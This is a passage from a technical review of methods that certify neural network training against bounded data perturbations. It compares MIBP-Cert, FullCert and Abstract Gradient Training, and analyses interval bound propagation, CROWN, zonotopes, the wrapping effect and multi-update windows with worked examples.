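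Lorenz and colleagues compared *MIBP-Cert* with *FullCert* and with Abstract Gradient Training, for which they combined interval bounds with CROWN, a method that carries linear bounds through the layers. Every training example could change by up to ε in each feature. The certified accuracies on Two-Moons were:

| Method | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
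| Abstract Gradient Training | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

For the two smaller values of ε, the methods differ by at most about one percentage point, or two of the 200 test points. At ε = 0.01, *MIBP-Cert* loses almost nothing, while the other two methods lose more than ten points. This is expected from the one-parameter example, because the error of interval subtraction grows in proportion to the width of the box.

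The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Lorenz and colleagues took *FullCert*'s numbers from the earlier paper, where the default was 1,000 training points in batches of 100, so each epoch had ten updates that each widened the box. For Abstract Gradient Training, they ran new experiments with a matching network and perturbation model, which makes that comparison closer. Even so, the result depends heavily on the setup. An earlier version of the paper, which called its method BiCert, reported 44.9% for Abstract Gradient Training at ε = 0.01.

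Lorenz and colleagues also cite the small standard deviations as evidence of stability. At ε = 0.01 the paper lists 0.06 for *MIBP-Cert* and 11.20 for *FullCert*, but these numbers cannot be in the same unit. If one of ten runs classifies just one more test point correctly than the rest, the standard deviation is already about 0.15 percentage points, so the 0.06 must be a fraction, or six percentage points. That is still about half of *FullCert*'s standard deviation, but at ε = 0.001 the two methods are about level, with five points for *MIBP-Cert* and 4.4 for *FullCert*.

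The remaining experiments use tables of real data. Iris has four measurements per flower, and Lorenz and colleagues trained on 50 examples for two classes and 100 for three. Breast Cancer Wisconsin has 30 features and 369 training examples. The third dataset, the National Poll on Healthy Aging, is a health survey. The model predicts how often a person visits the doctor from 14 answers on topics such as employment, pain and sleep.

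The survey's answers are categories. Integer variables can require a changed answer to be another valid category, while the interval methods would also allow everything in between. The three datasets widen the range of perturbation models more than they increase the size of the training runs. Some of the test sets are very small. Iris has 25 test examples, so each one shifts certified accuracy by four percentage points.

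### A box can grow although every run converges

Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact updates overcome both of *FullCert*'s theoretical problems. They are right that the intervals can now shrink, as the one-parameter example confirms. Their other argument concerns the distance from the optimum. They reason that if the certifier adds no unreachable values during the update, the troublesome term can have the wrong sign only if it has the wrong sign for some individual pair of parameters and optimum. The standard assumptions about convex training rule out such a pair.

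This argument covers the points that the update produces, but the certifier then encloses those points in a box. With one parameter, the box is an interval and adds nothing. With several parameters, it adds corners that no run reaches, and these can outweigh the contraction. The following derivation gives an example with three parameters. Let the loss be

L(θ) = 0.1(θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃²) + 0.15(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)² − (y₁θ₁ + y₂θ₂ + y₃θ₃),

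where each yᵢ depends on the data and may lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01. Linear regression on three positively correlated features leads to a quadratic loss of this kind. With a step size of 1, the update for the first parameter is

θ₁′ = 0.5θ₁ − 0.3θ₂ − 0.3θ₃ + y₁,

and the other two follow the same pattern. The update matrix A has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.3 everywhere else.

Every run converges. If all three parameters are off by the same amount, the update multiplies this error by 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the errors add up to zero, the update multiplies each error by 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Any error is a combination of these two kinds, so the eigenvalues of A are −0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. Each update therefore shrinks the distance to the optimum by at least 20%.

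Now suppose the current box lets each parameter range from −1 to 1, and we ignore the yᵢ. The largest possible θ₁′ is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, at θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = −1, θ₃ = −1. This maximum is exact, so no solver can find a tighter bound. By symmetry, every parameter ranges from −1.1 to 1.1 after the update. The tightest possible box is therefore 1.1 times as wide as the old one, even though the update moves every point in the old box closer to the optimum.

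θ₁′ and θ₂′ reach their maxima at different corners of the old box, so no run attains both. The new box still contains corners such as (1.1, −1.1, −1.1), which no point in the old box maps to, and the next update maps that corner to θ₁′ = 1.21.

When the yᵢ are included, the width follows the rule w′ = 1.1w + 0.02. Interval subtraction gave the same rule for one parameter, so the width again reaches 23.3 after 50 updates and 2,756 after 100. The values each parameter can actually reach never span more than 0.13. Exact bounding only slows the growth, since interval subtraction would multiply the width by 2.1 at every update here.

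A smaller step does not solve the problem, because with step size α the factor becomes 1 + 0.1α, which is still above 1. For a quadratic loss and small steps, the box can shrink in every parameter only if each parameter's own second derivative exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its mixed second derivatives with the other parameters. In this example the second derivative is 0.5 and the sum is 0.6. In a network with thousands of parameters, each sum has thousands of terms.

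Even if every run converges and the certifier solves each update exactly, the boxes are therefore not guaranteed to stay bounded. This is compatible with Lorenz and colleagues' report that they never saw bounds diverge towards infinity in their experiments, because their Two-Moons runs had only about 5 to 10 updates. Growth by a factor of 1.1 per update amounts to a factor of only 2.6 over ten updates. Their report is good evidence that exact updates prevent the rapid divergence seen with *FullCert*, but the runs were too short to show whether slower growth would eventually make the bounds useless.

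### The wrapping effect

In interval analysis, this kind of growth is called the wrapping effect. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, describes it as the overestimation that results from enclosing a set in a simple shape. If each step of a computation starts from the previous step's enclosure, the enclosure can grow exponentially while the true set stays small.

Revol's example is a digital filter, which computes each value from the two before it and an input that varies slightly around 10:

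xₙ = 1.8xₙ₋₁ − 0.9xₙ₋₂ + 0.047(uₙ + uₙ₋₁ + uₙ₋₂).

The values settle around 14. The intervals are 117 wide after ten steps, and about 10³³ wide after 100.

For any iteration xₙ₊₁ = Axₙ + b, each update multiplies the widths of the box by |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries. The exact iteration converges if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1, but the widths still diverge if the spectral radius of |A| is above 1. This can happen because taking absolute values removes the minus signs that let errors cancel. The spectral radii of A and |A| are about 0.95 and 2.2 for the filter, and 0.8 and 1.1 for the three-parameter example.

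Rotating the box so that its sides fit the iteration better can reduce the effect. Revol tested several rotations on matrices with 10 and 100 dimensions, but the widths still diverged with all of them, usually within about 50 steps. Affine arithmetic, which writes each quantity as a sum of shared error terms, kept the 10-dimensional iterations bounded, but took about eight seconds, compared with a hundredth of a second for the ordinary box. In 100 dimensions it took more than 70 seconds, and the bounds eventually diverged.

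*Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses shared error terms to certify the training of linear regression models. It describes the possible datasets with symbols that each range from −1 to 1, so an uncertain label might be 3 + 0.1e₁. Training computes with these expressions, so a parameter that depends on the label also contains e₁. If e₁ appears in two parameters, they can only vary together. When the example returns in a later epoch, its label still contains the same e₁. If the expressions are linear, the resulting set of parameters is a zonotope, a polytope with parallel opposite faces. This representation keeps the dependence between parameters and the dependence between the parameters and the data, both of which a box discards.

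The expressions do not stay linear, because the gradient multiplies parameters by features. When both contain symbols, each update produces products of higher order, and the size of the exact description grows exponentially with the number of updates. Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the exact description after every update with a linear zonotope that encloses it. This keeps each update computationally manageable but brings back the wrapping problem. In one of their examples, the zonotopes kept growing even though a bounded zonotope containing all the optimal parameters existed.

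A special simplification step solves this for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large parameters, by guaranteeing convergence to a fixed zonotope. A formula gives that zonotope directly. The method relies on the simple form of the gradient in linear regression and does not cover networks with ReLUs.

The most effective remedy in Revol's tests was to keep the ordinary box but compute it only after every k-th step, with k large enough that the k steps combined shrink the box. This was fast and kept the bounds from diverging in both 10 and 100 dimensions. Revol calls it an ad hoc solution for iterations with a fixed matrix, but certifiers can apply the same idea to training by bounding several updates together.

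## Bounding several updates together

To apply Revol's remedy to training, a certifier gives the solver several consecutive updates at once and computes a parameter box only after the last of them. *Abstract Gradient Training*, by Sosnin and colleagues, calls this rolling-horizon decomposition. The updates in each sub-problem form a window. The window length w is the number of updates in the window, and the window step p is the number of updates by which it moves forward after each sub-problem. With w = p = 1, the method bounds one update at a time, as *MIBP-Cert* does. If w is the length of the whole run, the only sub-problem is the full-run problem.

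Researchers who verify neural networks that steer a robot or vehicle also choose between analyzing one time step at a time and analyzing several together. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) calls the first approach "concrete" and the second "symbolic". Concrete analysis adds error because each step starts from a set that is already too large. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) names scalability as the key challenge for symbolic analysis.

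### What enters and leaves a window

Suppose w = 5 and the certifier is bounding the parameters after update 20. In the sub-problem, the box from update 15 limits the starting parameters. The sub-problem also contains the batches of updates 16 to 20, with a yes/no variable for each example that may change, and it encodes the forward pass, backward pass and update rule for each of these updates as in the full-run problem. The parameters after updates 16 to 19 are ordinary variables with no box of their own. The solver minimizes and maximizes each parameter after update 20, and only these lower and upper bounds pass to the next window.

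Within the window, an example that appears in two batches has the same change in both, but each new window has to allow for the full budget n again.

The induction proof for single updates also works for windows of several updates. If the box after update 15 contains every reachable parameter setting, so does the box after update 20. The proof fails if the starting box omits any reachable setting. Sosnin and colleagues describe the sliding window as "ignoring" older updates because their influence diminishes over time. Taken literally, ignoring those updates would be unsound, but the formal definition of their framework starts each step from an enclosing set.

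A certifier may summarize the updates before a window in a box, but it may not drop them. In the one-parameter model with step size 0.1, the update is θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1y, and the reachable values eventually span a width of 0.2. If a window of five updates started from the single value that training on the original data had reached, the resulting interval would have width 0.2 · (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.08 and would miss more than half of the reachable values. The influence of any one old update fades, but together the older updates account for 59% of the width.

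### Two updates in the three-parameter example

In the three-parameter example of the previous section, each single-update bound widened the box by a factor of 1.1, even though every run converged. Two updates together multiply the parameters by A². Its diagonal entries are 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.43, and the others are 2 · 0.5 · (−0.3) + 0.3² = −0.21. Leaving out the data terms yᵢ again,

θ₁″ = 0.43θ₁ − 0.21θ₂ − 0.21θ₃.

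If each parameter starts between −1 and 1, the largest possible θ₁″ is 0.43 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.85. Bounding the two updates separately gives 1.1 · 1.1 = 1.21. The second figure is larger because it allows for the corner (1.1, −1.1, −1.1) of the intermediate box, which no run reaches. The first update takes (1, −1, −1) to (1.1, −0.5, −0.5), and the next update takes θ₁ from there to 0.85.

With the data terms included, the width of the box, now written w, becomes w″ = 0.85w + 0.042 after two updates and eventually settles at 0.28. Bounding more updates together brings it closer to the true width.

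| Updates per window | Factor, bounded together | Factor, bounded one by one | Width at which the box settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | grows without limit |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1.61 | 0.15 |
| Whole run | – | – | 0.13 |

For any quadratic loss on which training converges, the box shrinks over a long enough window. The update matrix is then symmetric, so k updates together multiply the longest side of the box by at most √m · ρᵏ, where m is the number of parameters and ρ < 1 is the matrix's spectral radius. With 10,000 parameters, this bound guarantees shrinking for windows of at least 21 updates if ρ = 0.8 and at least 459 if ρ = 0.99. The guarantee does not carry over to neural networks, because they have no fixed update matrix.

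Quadratic losses are also easier for the solver. Ranjan, Park and colleagues (2024) encode a fixed number of iterations of standard optimization methods, including gradient steps, in one mixed-integer program and maximize the remaining error. Their problems are quadratic, so each iteration needs only linear or piecewise linear constraints, without the products of unknown weights and activations that arise in network training. Even so, they developed a special bound-tightening procedure to make the method scale better.

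### Separate and overlapping windows

If p = w, each window starts where the previous one ended. If p is smaller, the windows overlap. With w = 4 and p = 2, they cover updates 1–4, 3–6, 5–8 and so on. To bound updates 3–6, the certifier needs a box after update 2, which it can compute from the known initial parameters. Later windows have a stored box at their starting point only if w is a multiple of p.

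Overlapping windows take about w/p times as many solves as non-overlapping ones, and on their own they don't tighten the final box. In the example, the box after update 8 depends on the box after update 4, which depends only on the initial parameters, so the window ending at update 6 doesn't affect either box.

The overlap becomes useful when a window also includes the stored boxes for the updates in its middle. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) does this for the layers of a trained network. Each window covers a few layers, starts from stored bounds on the first, and keeps the stored bounds on all the layers in between.

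The same technique works in the three-parameter example. Starting from a box between −1 and 1, the parameters lie within ±1.1 after one update and, with a two-update window, within ±0.85 after two. A second window covers updates 2 and 3. With either the ±1.1 box or the ±0.85 box alone, it gives a bound of ±0.935 after update 3. Each box rules out corners that the other allows, so including both in the sub-problem tightens the bound to ±0.683, which is exactly what a window over all three updates would give.

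### The half-moons experiment

The half-moons run in *Abstract Gradient Training* appears to be the only experiment that varies the window length in training. It has 128 points, ten parameters and at most one flipped label. Training made seven passes over the data in batches of 64, for 14 updates. Sosnin and colleagues used separate windows and limited each solve to one hour. The table gives the total width of the final box, with runtime in seconds in parentheses.

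| Updates per window | Exact (MIQCP) | Products replaced (MILP) | Yes/no variables made continuous (QP) | Both (LP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198.5 (290) | 207.5 (355) | 296.4 (4,418) | 311.3 (66) |
| 3 | 79.0 (54,192) | 78.2 (37,849) | 244.8 (28,954) | 275.4 (60) |
| 5 | 52.2 (54,634) | 55.8 (58,724) | 233.5 (30,689) | 243.7 (86) |
| 7 | 65.1 (67,847) | 65.5 (66,705) | 220.7 (25,170) | 228.5 (105) |
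| 14 (full run) | 15.3 (3,240) | 16.6 (9,020) | 201.9 (33,157) | 207.7 (157) |

For comparison, interval bound propagation (IBP) gave a width of 339.7.

In the exact version, lengthening the window from one update to five cut the width of the box by almost three quarters, but it was still 3.4 times as wide as the tightest possible box, which comes from the full run. The relaxed versions with continuous yes/no variables gained much less, because a longer window cannot remove the relaxation's error.

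Part of the improvement comes from a smaller budget of label flips. The perturbation model allows the attacker one flip in the whole run, but the certifier has to allow for a different flip in each window. Over 14 updates, that means 14 flips with one-update windows, five with windows of three updates, three with windows of five, and two with windows of seven. Only the full-run problem limits the attacker to one flip.

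The exact full run took 54 minutes and gave tighter bounds than windows of three, five or seven updates, which took 15 to 19 hours. This is surprising because problems are usually split to save time. Only one-update windows were faster than the full run, but their box was 13 times as wide.

The number of solves doesn't explain this. Each window requires 20 problems, a minimum and a maximum for each of the ten parameters. If the reported runtimes are sums over all the problems, the averages for the exact version are:

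| Updates per window | Windows | Problems | Average time per problem | Hinge variables per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 280 | 1 s | 64 |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 542 s | up to 192 |
| 5 | 3 | 60 | 911 s | up to 320 |
| 7 | 2 | 40 | 1,696 s | 448 |
| 14 (full run) | 1 | 20 | 162 s | 896 |

The last column counts the yes/no variables for the hinge loss. A full-run problem has twice as many as a seven-update problem, but the solver finished it ten times as fast on average.

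### Why the full run was easier to solve

Sosnin and colleagues don't explain this result, so the following explanation is an inference. The full run starts from known parameters, and a budget of one flip allows only 129 datasets, including the original. Once the solver has fixed which label flips, ordinary training determines all 14 updates, so the solver has nothing left to search.

In a later window, fixing the flip determines much less, because the ten starting parameters can still lie anywhere in a wide box and their values affect whether an example contributes to the gradient. The solver then has to branch on many hinge variables that the data alone would have determined in the full run. These undetermined variables also have a large effect on the parameters. With a learning rate of 5 and batches of 64, an example changes each weight by either nothing or 5/64 ≈ 0.08 times the corresponding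 feature.

Results on neural network controllers support the link between wide bounds and slow solves. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) bounds the states that a controlled system can reach over four time steps. Methods that produced tighter intermediate bounds made the solves significantly faster.

If this explanation is right, the full run's advantage should shrink as the budget grows. With 128 labels, a budget of up to two flips allows 8,257 datasets, and a budget of up to five allows about 276 million. The later full-run experiments by Sosnin and colleagues fit this pattern, since the solver could prove the optimum for label flips only when the budget was small.

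### Why seven updates gave a wider box than five

Making windows longer is guaranteed to help only if it removes cuts without adding new ones. Windows of five updates cut the run after updates 5 and 10, while windows of seven cut it after update 7. Neither set of cuts contains the other, so either box could be wider, even with exact solves. With exact solves, the full run must give the narrowest box because it has no cuts, and one-update windows must give the widest because they cut after every update.

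The time limit is the more likely cause. The first seven-update window starts from the known parameters and covers half of the full run, so its 20 problems together probably took no longer than the 3,240 seconds that the full run took. That leaves about 64,600 seconds for the second window, or 3,230 seconds per problem, close to the limit of 3,600. Most of these problems probably ran out of time, in which case the solver returned a dual bound, which is valid but wider than the true range. With five-update windows, the same calculation gives about 1,285 seconds per problem after the first window.

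The other columns support this. With both simplifications, each problem takes only seconds, and the box does get narrower from five updates to seven. At three updates, the exact version gave a slightly wider box than the version with products replaced, 79.0 against 78.2. If the solver finishes both, a relaxation can't give a tighter box than the exact problem, so the solver probably stopped early on some of the exact problems there too.

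### When windows might pay off

Brute-force retraining gives the same box that the full-run solver took 54 minutes to compute. The half-moons experiment is therefore useful for measuring how much precision the windows lose, but it provides little evidence about runs with too many possible datasets to enumerate.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite ranking in experiments on trained digit-recognition networks. With a limit of 30 seconds per solve, the ranges for the neurons' inputs averaged 12.38 when each problem covered a window of a few layers and 12.87 when it included all the preceding layers. With windows, verification took 155 seconds on average instead of 202 and succeeded on 80 of 85 test cases instead of 79. The larger problems could not have given wider ranges if solved to completion, so the time limit must have stopped some of them early.

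The pixels in these problems vary continuously, so the full problem doesn't reduce to a small number of cases as it did in the half-moons run. Training certification has the same difficulty when features may change by up to ε. Fixing which examples change then still leaves the size of each change undetermined, so the full-run problem loses the small number of cases that probably made it fast on half-moons.

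## Bounding one update layer by layer

Exact solving is slow even for one update of a tiny network. On Two-Moons, with 102 parameters and features that could change by 0.0001, Lorenz and colleagues measured 19 seconds per epoch for *MIBP-Cert* and 0.014 seconds for *FullCert*. *FullCert* needs no solver because it uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which splits the update by layer and uses interval arithmetic to compute bounds on each quantity from bounds it already has.

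### The forward pass

At the start of an update, the certifier has an interval for every parameter, from the current box, and an interval for every feature and label, from the perturbation model. Let zₖ₋₁ be the values that enter layer k, with z₀ = x. The layer computes

uₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ and zₖ = ReLU(uₖ),

except that the last layer has no ReLU, so its u is the output ŷ.

Write w⁻ and w⁺ for the lower and upper bounds of a weight, and z⁻ and z⁺ for those of the value it multiplies. The product wz then lies between the smallest and the largest of the four numbers

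w⁻z⁻, w⁻z⁺, w⁺z⁻, w⁺z⁺.

For instance, a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and a value between 0 and 2 give a product between 0 and 2.2. To bound a neuron, the certifier adds up the lower bounds of its products and its bias, and does the same with the upper bounds. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the bounds on the next layer's inputs.

### The backward pass

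The first gradient to bound is that of the loss with respect to the output. For squared error it is 2(ŷ − y), so

2(ŷ⁻ − y⁺) ≤ ∂L/∂ŷ ≤ 2(ŷ⁺ − y⁻).

From there the certifier works back from the last layer to the first, using the ordinary rules of backpropagation with intervals in place of numbers:

∂L/∂uₖ = ReLU′(uₖ) · ∂L/∂zₖ (skipped for the last layer),

∂L/∂Wₖ = ∂L/∂uₖ · (zₖ₋₁)ᵀ,

∂L/∂zₖ₋₁ = (Wₖ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂uₖ.

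The derivative ReLU′ is 1 if the neuron is certainly active and 0 if it is certainly inactive. If the interval for uₖ contains zero, the derivative can be either, so the certifier uses the interval from 0 to 1. The interval for a weight's gradient is the product of the interval for the gradient at the neuron the weight feeds and the interval for the value the weight multiplies. The gradient for a bias is ∂L/∂uₖ.

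| Quantity to bound | Bounds it needs |
|---|---|
| Values uₖ and zₖ | zₖ₋₁ from the layer below, Wₖ and bₖ from the box |
| Gradient at the output | ŷ from the forward pass, y from the perturbation model |
| Gradient at uₖ | Gradient at zₖ, and uₖ from the forward pass |
| Gradient for Wₖ | Gradient at uₖ, and zₖ₋₁ from the forward pass |
| Gradient at zₖ₋₁ | Gradient at uₖ, and Wₖ from the box |

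Each step uses only bounds from earlier steps, so the reasoning isn't circular. The weight intervals all come from the box before the update, and the new gradient intervals affect the forward pass only in the next update. Since each step gives valid bounds when its inputs are valid, the gradient intervals contain every gradient that the allowed data and parameters can produce. Real training computes all gradients at the old parameters, so a certifier that updated the interval for layer 2 before bounding layer 1 would be analysing a different algorithm.

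### Which shared input the intervals lose

The small example network in the *MIBP-Cert* paper has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and output ŷ = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, with v₁ = −1 and v₂ = 1. For inputs between 0 and 2, layer-wise bounds put ŷ between −4 and 2, while joint reasoning puts it between −4 and 0.

The false upper bound of 2 combines h₁ = 0, which requires x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, with h₂ = 2, which requires x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. These can't both hold, because x₁ would have to be 0 for one neuron and 2 for the other. The intervals allow the combination because they don't track that both neurons share x₁.

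The backward pass adds more error. Lorenz and colleagues use the hinge loss in this example, but squared error shows the effect more clearly. With a correct label of 1, the gradient at the output is 2(ŷ − 1), which interval arithmetic bounds between −10 and 2. Multiplying this by h₂, which lies between 0 and 2, gives an interval of −20 to 4 for the gradient of v₂, while the true range is −6.25 to 0.

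Better forward bounds would correct only the upper end. With the exact range for ŷ, the output gradient lies between −10 and −2, and the gradient for v₂ between −20 and 0. The lower end stays at −20 because the input lost this time is x₂, so the calculation multiplies an output gradient of −10, which requires x₂ = 2, by h₂ = 2, which requires x₂ = 0.

### CROWN with interval weights

CROWN keeps part of the dependence on the inputs by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, the input of h₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Substituting this into the output gives

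ŷ ≤ −(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂.

The right-hand side is at most 1, halfway between the interval bound of 2 and the true maximum of 0.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output, replacing the ReLUs with lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses a neuron's upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The standard algorithm can always pick the right line because the weights, and therefore the signs of the coefficients, are known.

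In training certification the coefficients are intervals, and Sosnin and colleagues extended CROWN to handle them. If v₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, it is positive, and the method gives ŷ ≤ 1.1, compared with 2.2 from IBP. If v₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, its sign is unknown and neither line is a valid bound for all its values, so the algorithm uses constant bounds for that neuron. Here h₂ lies between 0 and 2, which gives ŷ ≤ 2.2, the same bound as IBP. As the parameter intervals widen during training, more weights have an unknown sign, which probably reduces the benefit of CROWN in later updates.

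CROWN can be looser than IBP, because the result of multiplying several interval matrices depends on the order in which the products are computed. Suppose a weight between 0 and 1 multiplies the sum of two known values, 1 and −1. IBP works from the input forwards, so it adds the values first and gets exactly 0. CROWN works from the output backwards, so it multiplies each value by the weight interval before adding, which gives −1 to 1. The backward order can give tighter bounds when the uncertainty is in the inputs. In tests on the household electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues found that CROWN gave tighter parameter intervals for deeper networks, while IBP could do better for shallow, wide ones. In their other experiments, they computed both and kept the tighter bound for each quantity.

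CROWN could in principle bound the forward and backward passes together, but straight lines give loose bounds on the functions in the backward pass. The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0. For u between −1 and 1, a line that starts at 0 at u = −1 and stays above this step must reach 1 at u = 0 and therefore 2 at u = 1, where the constant bound is 1. Sosnin and colleagues add that linear bounds on the softmax function, which turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, can be orders of magnitude looser than the constants 0 and 1. They got the tightest results with IBP or CROWN for the forward pass and IBP for the backward pass.

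### What the bounds cost

Multiplying two interval matrices takes at most about four times as long as multiplying ordinary ones, so IBP takes roughly four times as long as an ordinary forward and backward pass. Rump's algorithm is one standard way to reach this speed. It works with midpoints and radii and loses a little precision. For example, the product of two numbers between 0 and 2 lies between 0 and 4, but the algorithm returns the interval from −2 to 4.

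Sosnin and colleagues report that the measured overhead is typically less than twice the time of standard training. This is compatible with four times the arithmetic if matrix products take up only part of the running time or leave the GPU partly idle.

CROWN scales less well than IBP. For m layers of n neurons each, an ordinary pass takes time proportional to mn² per example, while CROWN takes time proportional to m²n³. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the time for IBP but quadruples it for CROWN, and doubling the width multiplies the time by four for IBP and by eight for CROWN. Interval weights add another factor of up to four. This growth is barely noticeable in small networks. On the Two-Moons network, Lorenz and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds per epoch with CROWN, less than four times the figure for IBP.

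### Why depth costs precision twice

Errors grow in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. A simple example is a network with three layers of 100 neurons each, including the output layer, and no ReLUs. Its weights are known, and each is randomly 0.1 or −0.1. Each neuron adds up 100 intervals scaled by 0.1, so the intervals become ten times wider with every layer and 1,000 times wider by the output. Differentiating the squared error doubles the width. The gradient then passes back through the third and second layers, which makes its interval another 100 times wider. At the first layer's neurons, the gradient interval is 200,000 times as wide as the feature intervals.

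An actual change in the data grows far less. A layer with such random weights can roughly double the length of a change at most, so the change grows by a factor of at most about 64 over the same path. The intervals are so much wider because they are computed as if every neuron took its worst-case value at once.

Wide forward bounds also make the gradient intervals wider. They leave more ReLUs with an input interval that contains zero, and the derivatives of those ReLUs then range from 0 to 1.

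The electricity experiments are consistent with this. Sosnin and colleagues observe that, in regression, changing the labels by a given amount loosens the bounds less than changing the features by the same amount. The difference is especially large in deep networks. The features enter both the forward and backward passes, while the label enters only the backward pass.

More recent work has the same problem. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) use Abstract Gradient Training to bound how much worse a model can be expected to perform on new data than on its training data. They trained small networks on features that a fixed model extracted from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The bounds became looser as they added hidden layers, and they call this loosening an inherent characteristic of interval bound propagation.

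### Why cross-entropy is loose with many classes

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to output ŷᵢ is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and pᵢ is the softmax probability

pᵢ = exp(ŷᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ŷⱼ).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(ŷᵢ) gives

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(ŷⱼ − ŷᵢ)), summed over all j other than i.

In this form, pᵢ clearly rises with ŷᵢ and falls with every other output. Its minimum over the output intervals therefore has ŷᵢ at its lower bound and all other outputs at their upper bounds, and its maximum has the reverse:

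1 / (1 + Σ exp(ŷⱼ⁺ − ŷᵢ⁻)) ≤ pᵢ ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(ŷⱼ⁻ − ŷᵢ⁺)).

For any single class, these are the tightest bounds the output intervals allow. The looseness comes from using them for all classes at once.

Suppose there are ten classes and every output lies between −1 and 1. Each probability then lies between 1/(1 + 9e²) ≈ 0.015 and 1/(1 + 9e⁻²) ≈ 0.451. The true probabilities add up to 1, but their upper bounds add up to 4.51. If a hidden neuron feeds all ten outputs with a weight of 1, its true gradient is the sum of all the pᵢ − yᵢ, which is always zero, but its interval runs from −0.85 to 3.51, even though the weights and the label are known exactly.

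A binary classifier with a single output avoids this because it computes only one probability, so bounding it can't lose the relationship between two. If the output lies between −1 and 1, the probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Consistent with this, Sosnin and colleagues report weaker guarantees for multi-class problems than for binary classification or regression.

Label flips widen the gradient interval further. If the label may be any class, each yᵢ can be 0 or 1, and the gradient for each output in the ten-class example ranges from −0.985 to 0.451. The interval can be narrower if the perturbation model allows flips only between certain classes. For a half-moons classifier with 128 hidden neurons, allowing up to five label flips gave bounds about as wide as allowing up to 200 small feature changes.

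### Sets that keep more than intervals

The shared symbols of a zonotope can record that two neurons depend on the same input. In the two-input network, write x₁ = 1 + e₁ and x₂ = 1 + e₂, with each symbol again between −1 and 1. A layer with known weights only adds and scales such expressions, so it introduces no error, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. A ReLU is also exact if its input cannot change sign. If the input can be positive or negative, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) notes, a zonotope can only approximate the result. The usual approximation adds a new symbol for the error. In the example, h₁ = 2 + e₁ + e₂ is exact, and h₂ becomes 0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₃. The output is then

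ŷ = h₂ − h₁ = −1.5 − 0.5e₁ − 1.5e₂ + 0.5e₃.

*From Points to Sets* (2026) gives the exact minimum of such an expression as the constant minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Here the minimum is −1.5 − 2.5 = −4, and the maximum is −1.5 + 2.5 = 1, the same upper bound as CROWN's.

The backward pass is harder because the gradient for a weight is a product. The output gradient 2(ŷ − 1) and h₂ both contain e₁, e₂ and e₃, so multiplying them produces terms such as e₁e₂ and e₂², which the certifier has to enclose, as in linear regression. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses an enclosure of this kind for the inner product of two zonotopes. Polynomial zonotopes allow products of symbols, so they can keep these terms. Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval for the remaining error, can also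 keep them up to a chosen degree.

The following table shows the range of the gradient for v₂ computed with each kind of set. The row for linear constraints uses the McCormick envelopes from the relaxed full-run problem, which also cover the backward pass.

| Set | Gradient for v₂ |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −20 to 4 |
| Linear constraints | −13.3 to 3 |
| Zonotope | −12 to 8.5 |
| Polynomial zonotope | −8.2 to 8 |
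| True range | −6.25 to 0 |

The richer sets improve the lower bound because they record that x₂ cannot be 0 and 2 at once. The two zonotopes have worse upper bounds than the interval because their approximation of the ReLU allows h₂ to be as low as −1, although a ReLU's output is never negative. The true gradient lies in all of the ranges, so a certifier can intersect them. Intersecting the interval range with the zonotope range gives −12 to 4.

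A set with a symbol for each uncertain weight would also help at the end of the update. The old parameter and its gradient would contain the same symbol, so part of the uncertainty would cancel in the subtraction. In the one-parameter example with step size 0.1, this would reduce the growth factor from 1.1 to 0.9.

Researchers have developed several of the necessary pieces. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) verifies trained networks whose weights vary because of imperfect manufacturing, a problem similar to bounding the forward pass of a training update. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) passes zonotopes back through all the layers, but its "gradient sets" describe how a loss changes when the set of outputs changes. They do not appear to enclose the gradient at every point in the set. Zhu and colleagues'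 zonotopes cover the whole update, but only for linear regression.

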